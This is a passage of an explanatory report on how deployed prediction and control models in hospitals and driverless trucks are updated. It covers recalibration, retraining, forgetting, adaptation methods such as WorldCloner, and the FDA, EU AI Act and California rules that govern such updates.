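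|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold for alerts | Recent scores, plus outcomes to check how many cases the model misses | Hours to days | It can hide a real rise in risk |
| Recalibration, which converts old predictions into corrected ones | Outcomes for about a hundred events or more | Weeks to months | A poor ranking stays poor |
| Retraining offline | Outcomes for thousands of recent cases | Months, including tests | The new model learns from too few or distorted records |
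| Fine-tuning, which trains the existing model further on new data | Fewer new cases than retraining | Days to weeks once the data exist | Catastrophic forgetting |
| Learning while acting | A constant stream of the system's own results | Minutes to months | Harmful experiments, and a policy that nobody has tested |

### What a small repair can fix

A hospital may be able to set a new alert threshold without data on patient outcomes. If nurses can respond to alerts for 5 per cent of patients, the hospital can set the threshold at the score that only 5 per cent of recent patients exceeded. This works well when new equipment has raised every score, as it did in the British mammography study. But if an epidemic doubles the share of patients in danger, a threshold that always flags 5 per cent will leave many of the additional ones without an alert.

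Recalibration changes the predicted risks themselves. A common method uses the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), of each prediction p:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

With the slope and intercept that Kopanitsa measured for System A in its later period (b = 0.71 and a = −0.36), recalibration lowers a prediction of 80 per cent to 65 per cent. The hospital has to estimate only two numbers, but it still has to wait for outcomes. With 100 deaths in the data, the estimated death rate is typically off by about 10 per cent of its value through chance alone, and a ward with ten deaths a month would need ten months to record 100. Recalibration also keeps patients in the same order of predicted risk as long as b is positive, so it could not have restored the discrimination that System A had lost.

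Retraining can improve the ranking, but Davis and colleagues warn against choosing it by default. It discards what the old model learned, may overfit a small set of recent patients, and sometimes does no better than recalibration. Statistical procedures can compare the options on the same patients and recommend one, but they test for statistical significance, and a statistically significant improvement may not change any patient's care. An update can also help patients on average while making predictions worse for one group, so the hospital has to check each group separately.

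Some models should not be adjusted to local conditions. Suppose a national model expects 4 per cent of a hospital's surgical patients to die, and 6 per cent do. If the hospital recalibrates the model to its own results, the expected rate rises to 6 per cent, which hides the hospital's poor record. Davis and colleagues therefore recommend central updates for models that compare hospitals, and local updates for models that guide the treatment of individual patients.

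### How new training erases old skills

Fine-tuning starts from the model's present parameters, which is why it needs less data. It is also why the model can forget. A model with two parameters is enough to show how this happens:

risk score = w₁ × (fast heart rate) + w₂ × (new drug)

Each reading is 1 if present and 0 if absent. At first nobody takes the drug, patients with a fast heart rate have a true score of 1, and training gives a weight of w₁ = 1 to fast heart rate and w₂ = 0 to the drug. Later, some patients with a fast heart rate take the drug, which removes the risk. Their true score is now 0, but the old model still predicts 1.

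Engineers now fine-tune the model on these new patients only. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the error. Both parameters have the same effect here, so both fall by the same amount until w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.5. The model now predicts the new patients' risk correctly, but for a patient with a fast heart rate who does not take the drug, it predicts 0.5 when the risk is still 1.

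The values w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1 would have fitted both groups. Training did not find them because the new data contained no patient for whom lowering w₁ was a mistake. The same thing can happen in a large neural network, where it is much harder to trace because millions of parameters are shared. In the Toronto simulation, it happened when the researchers trained for too long at each update.

A simple remedy is to mix old records into the new training data. In the example, the model then learns the values that fit everyone. This requires the hospital to keep the old records, and it assumes that they still describe the world correctly. If doctors have since changed how they treat patients who don't take the drug, the model will learn an outdated risk from the old records.

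### Experiments on patients and in traffic

A system that learns while it acts can discover the effect of a treatment only by giving it. Suppose 20 per cent of patients die under the usual treatment and 18 per cent would die under an alternative. A conventional trial would need about 6,000 patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A learned controller needs comparable data. Until it has them, it cannot reliably identify the better treatment, and some of its patients receive the worse one.

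Doctors run trials of that kind too, but an ethics committee approves the trial first, patients or their families normally consent, and an independent board can stop it. A controller that explores on its own has none of these protections unless people add them. Consent is hardly possible on a motorway, since the drivers around a truck have no way to refuse. A truck that tried following other vehicles more closely would also learn to favour shorter gaps for a long time, because they save time on every trip until the vehicle ahead brakes hard.

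Developers can avoid the danger by leaving the old policy in control and recording what the new one would have chosen. Comparing their choices shows where the policies disagree, but not what would have happened if the system had followed the new one. The same problem made the learned sepsis treatments so hard to evaluate.

No hospital system or driverless truck whose maker has described its updates revises its whole policy while treating a patient or driving. Omnipod 5 comes closest, by recalculating a baseline insulin rate every few days within fixed limits. DiDi's dispatcher does revise its policy as it works, but it assigns taxis rather than freight. Truck developers disclose so little that one of their systems could be an exception, although numbered releases like Aurora's suggest a policy that doesn't change by itself.

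### Training for change in advance

Hospitals would need fewer updates if models could be trained to tolerate future changes. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, the 2022 study cited earlier for its comparison of sepsis errors across nine years, tested whether this was possible. It used data from 53,150 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. The models predicted death, a long stay, sepsis and the need for a ventilator.

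Domain generalisation treats each period as a separate environment and aims to learn only patterns that hold in all of them. One such method, invariant risk minimisation, seeks an internal description of patients for which the same prediction rule works best in every period. Another gives extra weight to the period with the largest errors. Domain adaptation also uses data from recent patients whose outcomes are still unknown. In adversarial learning, for example, a second network is trained to predict which period a patient came from using the model's description of that patient, while the model is trained to produce descriptions that make this prediction fail.

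*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* compares these methods with ordinary training on data from the same years, 2008 to 2016, and tests all the models on patients from 2017 to 2019. Some of the methods did slightly better than ordinary training and some slightly worse. Using 1,500 unlabelled recent patients instead of 100 made no meaningful difference. The table shows the results for sepsis among 100 typical patients, 11 of whom develop it.

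| Training data | Sepsis cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010, ordinary training | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016, ordinary training | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016, plus 1,500 unlabelled patients from 2017–2019 (adversarial learning) | 3 | 28 |
| 2017–2019, ordinary training | 4 | 23 |

Training on six more years of ordinary data reduced missed cases by two and false alarms by three. The adaptation method then reduced false alarms by one more. The model trained on data from 2017 to 2019 raised the fewest false alarms, but a hospital could not have had it at the start of 2017 because that data did not exist yet.

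The failure makes sense if the relation between readings and outcomes has changed, because records without outcomes can't reveal such a change. Matching old and new patients can even do harm when the outcome rate has shifted, because it may remove a real difference.

The study covers one hospital and one kind of neural network, and its methods are now several years old. Later results still suggest that the benefit comes from new outcome data. The gains in the 2025 Toronto study came from training on labelled patients from the local hospital and from retraining after an alarm. In 2026, Singh and colleagues made a language model more tolerant of change through training alone, but they had first built altered tasks with known solutions, and a hospital cannot get labelled examples of next year's patients in advance.

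### WorldCloner: one observation, then practice

A method that learned from very few new outcomes would be valuable in a hospital, where each one involves a patient. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes WorldCloner, which combines a neural policy with a list of readable rules about how its world works and learns both from data.

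Each rule gives a situation, an action and an effect. In a grid world with a locked door, one rule might be: at square (3,5), facing east, holding the yellow key, "unlock" opens the lock. The situation can include ranges, such as any square from (1,1) to (5,2). After every step during training, WorldCloner compares what happened with its rules and does one of the following:

- If a rule predicted the result, it leaves the rules alone.
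- If a rule has the right action and effect but its range is too narrow, it widens the range.
- If a rule applied but predicted the wrong effect, it splits the rule to cut out the exception.
- If no rule fits, it writes a new one for exactly this situation.

The rules and the policy then stay frozen until the world contradicts them. Suppose somebody changes the lock so that only the blue key fits. The controller tries the yellow key and nothing happens. One such observation is enough to delete the old rule and record that the yellow key has no effect. (WorldCloner starts to update only after two failed predictions in a row, so "a single observation" describes the correction and not the whole response.)

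The policy still has to learn what to do instead. WorldCloner lets it practise in a simulator that runs on the corrected rules, where it can reach the locked door with the yellow key many times without taking a step in the real grid. In the experiments, 40 per cent of the practice was simulated and 60 per cent was real. With a larger simulated share, the policy did not fully recover.

Balloch and colleagues compared WorldCloner with plain PPO, which has no world model, and with DreamerV2, which learns a neural world model and trains its policy entirely inside it. The table shows how many real steps each method needed after a change to reach 95 per cent of its final performance, averaged over three runs.

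| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door (delta) | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Deadly lava becomes safe (shortcut) | 139,000 | Never adapted | 83,000 |
| Safe lava becomes deadly (barrier) | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

WorldCloner beat PPO every time, but DreamerV2 adapted first when the key changed. Balloch and colleagues call DreamerV2's lead slight, although it needed only a little over half as many real steps as WorldCloner. They stress that DreamerV2 made 382 million policy updates to adapt, while WorldCloner made 1.63 million. For a drug pump, the real steps would matter far more, because mistreating a patient is much worse than using extra computing time.

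DreamerV2 never found the shortcut in 2.5 million steps. The old route around the lava still worked, so its policy kept taking it and collected no new experience. Its world model therefore kept predicting that lava was deadly, and the policy's simulated practice stayed the same. The other two methods chose actions randomly enough to step on the lava eventually, but each took more than 25,000 steps to react to the change.

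The advantage of readable rules depends on having the right facts to put in them. WorldCloner got the colour of the key, the position of the door and the contents of the controller's inventory directly from the simulator. A pump has no equivalent list for a patient. Balloch later worked on this problem with a network that produces named facts from robot data, such as whether a mug is in the microwave. The network was right 91.9 per cent of the time on average. At that accuracy, if a rule depended on 20 such facts with independent errors, all of them would be right only about 18 per cent of the time.

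Grid worlds also have no noise. If ordinary variation in a patient caused one in ten predictions to fail, two failures in a row would occur by chance about once in a hundred checks, and WorldCloner would start rewriting correct rules.

### The vendor's permission

To update many of its models, a hospital first needs the vendor's permission. US law exempts some software that only supports a clinician's decision from review as a medical device, which leaves the vendor and the hospital to maintain it. Davis and colleagues note that a licence may forbid the hospital to recalibrate or retrain the model, and that vendors often document their training too poorly for anyone else to repeat it. A hospital that finds a fault then has to either switch the model off or wait for a new version.

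Vanderbilt built its own suicide-risk model, so it can retrain the model when it chooses. Davis and colleagues want other hospitals to have more of this freedom, and they want vendors to provide clear maintenance plans. A small hospital with few patients and no data scientists could do little with this freedom. Davis and colleagues suggest that such hospitals could share data to monitor and update their models together.

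Staff also need to know about an update. The American College of Surgeons revises its surgical risk models about twice a year and puts a banner on its online calculator, so surgeons know why a familiar kind of patient may have a different score. Without the notice, a doctor who has learned to treat a score of 30 as high risk could misread the new version's scores.

### Changes the FDA approves in advance

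If a model does count as a medical device, the manufacturer generally needs new authorisation from the FDA for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Requiring this for every retraining would discourage repairs. In December 2022 Congress therefore gave the agency explicit power to authorise a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes later changes when the device first goes through review. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application.

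Under the FDA's guidance, a plan should describe the changes, set out a protocol for making them, and assess their benefits and risks. The protocol covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, including the results that a new version must achieve. A plan for a sepsis model might allow retraining every six months on data from named hospitals, provided that the new version catches at least 80 per cent of cases in every age group. If a version catches only 75 per cent in the oldest group, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The manufacturer also can't use the plan to turn the model into one that recommends drug doses, because the device has to keep its intended use.

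In February 2020, before the law changed, the agency authorised Caption Guidance, learned software that helps a nurse or doctor position an ultrasound probe to take pictures of the heart. The manufacturer's application included an early example of a plan for future modifications.

The guidance does not rule out continuous learning, since it covers updates that software makes automatically as well as those that people make. But the manufacturer has to describe the changes beforehand and show how it will test them. This requirement suits a pump that adjusts one setting within limits much better than a controller that might learn any policy.

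### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act follows a similar principle. The provider of a high-risk system must show that it meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the original assessment. Article 15 also requires developers of these systems to limit the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later learning. This kind of feedback arises when nurses act on a model's warnings.

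These duties are not yet in force. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Road vehicles are largely outside this part of the Act because the EU regulates them through a separate vehicle approval system.

### Trucks: certify first, recall later

Driving software in the United States undergoes no federal review equivalent to the FDA's. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA steps in afterwards if it finds a defect. For nearly a decade the agency has encouraged developers of automated vehicles to publish safety self-assessments. According to a 2026 analysis by the law firm Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, the assessments are voluntary, NHTSA neither approves nor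 comments on them, and companies have tended to submit general descriptions.

A developer can install a new driving policy across its fleet without a federal regulator's approval. This allows quick fixes, such as the software Waymo sent out in June 2026 after its cars entered closed lanes. It also allowed an update that apparently made Waymo's cars worse at stopping for school buses.

### California's million miles

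On 28 April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) lifted the state's ban on automated vehicles of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a developer of heavy trucks to complete 500,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before it can start a commercial service. The testing must cover all the conditions in which the truck is meant to operate, and up to 400,000 miles of each stage can come from other states.

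Test miles driven outside California count only if the conditions were the same as or comparable to those in California, which the department judges by road type, speeds, climate and signs. Tests on a Texas freeway might support an application for the Central Valley, but would be unlikely to support one for a snowy pass in the Sierra Nevada.

The developer must also submit a description of its safety case, including a section on the risks specific to machine learning. It must certify that its trucks cannot drive themselves outside their operational design domain, which is hard to guarantee when a truck may fail to detect conditions such as ice.

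The developer of a heavy truck needs an updated safety case and another 250,000 test miles to change the terms of a permit. Covington counts seven kinds of change that require this step, including a different level of automation and different days of operation. Ten trucks each driving 200,000 miles a year would take about six and a half weeks to cover the distance, and the department would then need time to review the application.

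Test miles are better at revealing common faults than at proving safety. By the calculation used for Aurora's record, a million miles without an injury crash would rule out rates above 3 per million miles. An additional 250,000 such miles, taken alone, would rule out only rates above 12 per million, more than three times the human rate in the cities where Waymo operates. A fault that occurred once every 700,000 miles, as the closed-lane entries may have on motorways, would have about a 30 per cent chance of appearing in the additional miles and a 76 per cent chance in the full million. If the developer changed its software several times during testing, the final version would have driven only some of those miles.

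The state does not review every change. The department had proposed requiring companies that test driverless vehicles to file a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change to their main safety information. Companies objected that "material" was undefined and that the paperwork would be heavy. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records that the department dropped the proposal. It now receives a description of the safety case with certain applications or on request. A company that retrains its driving policy can therefore install the new version without sending the department a new safety case, unless the update falls under one of the seven changes. The department describes a safety case as a document that developers must keep refining, so the version in its files may be well out of date.

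The department has stronger powers after something goes wrong. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists limits the department can impose on the size of a company's fleet and on where, how fast and in what weather it drives. If local officials close an area electronically in an emergency, the company has two minutes to order its fleet out, during which a truck at motorway speed covers about 3.5 kilometres.

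*Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the state had begun to approve tests of heavy trucks, with Aurora and Kodiak among the first. The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, sued the department that month. Peter Finn, one of the union's leaders, told the Los Angeles Times (*California regulators rushed their decision on driverless trucks, Teamsters' lawsuit says*, 2026) that Waymo's record shows automated vehicles "can't deal with unanticipated circumstances". He cited the San Francisco power cut and said such systems fail completely whenever anything goes wrong.

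That goes too far, since Waymo says its cars passed 7,000 dark signals successfully on the day of the power cut. Finn's narrower worry, that a heavy truck could do far more damage than a taxi in such a failure, is reasonable. The lawsuit is about procedure, so a court could decide it either way without considering how a truck copes with a flooded road. The union argues that the department broke state law by not completing the full economic study that California requires for rules with an impact above 50 million dollars in a year. William Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, replies that the department spent more than a year on proposals, hearings and revisions.

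### A tested policy or a current one?

A strong argument for locking a policy is that test miles are evidence about the version of the software that drove them. A system that updated itself every night would start each morning with almost no such evidence. Investigators would also struggle to explain a crash if the policy had changed since. When a locked policy makes a mistake, engineers can reproduce it and check that they have fixed it.

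Supporters of adaptation reply that a test also provides evidence only about the conditions in which it was run. A sepsis model that passed every test in 2019 had not been tested on patients with COVID-19. If approval takes six months and conditions change every three, the approved version will be out of date for most of the time it is in use, however carefully it was tested.

How much the two sides disagree depends on how fast conditions change. When harmful changes come a few times a year, a manufacturer can retrain, test and release a new version for each, as Aurora does, and a predetermined change control plan makes this practical for medical devices. The two sides still disagree about changes that come within hours, which are too fast for tested releases.

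Approving the procedure for updates instead of each version leaves a difficult choice about which patients to test the model on. Suppose a plan allows a retrained sepsis model into service only if it does at least as well as the old one on a fixed set of past patients. If a new treatment has changed which readings signal danger, a correct model will do worse on those patients and fail the test. If the test uses only last month's patients, a model that no longer works well for patients with influenza may pass, and the hospital will not find out until winter. A manufacturer needs to test on both groups and decide, before seeing the results, how much accuracy on past patients it is willing to give up.
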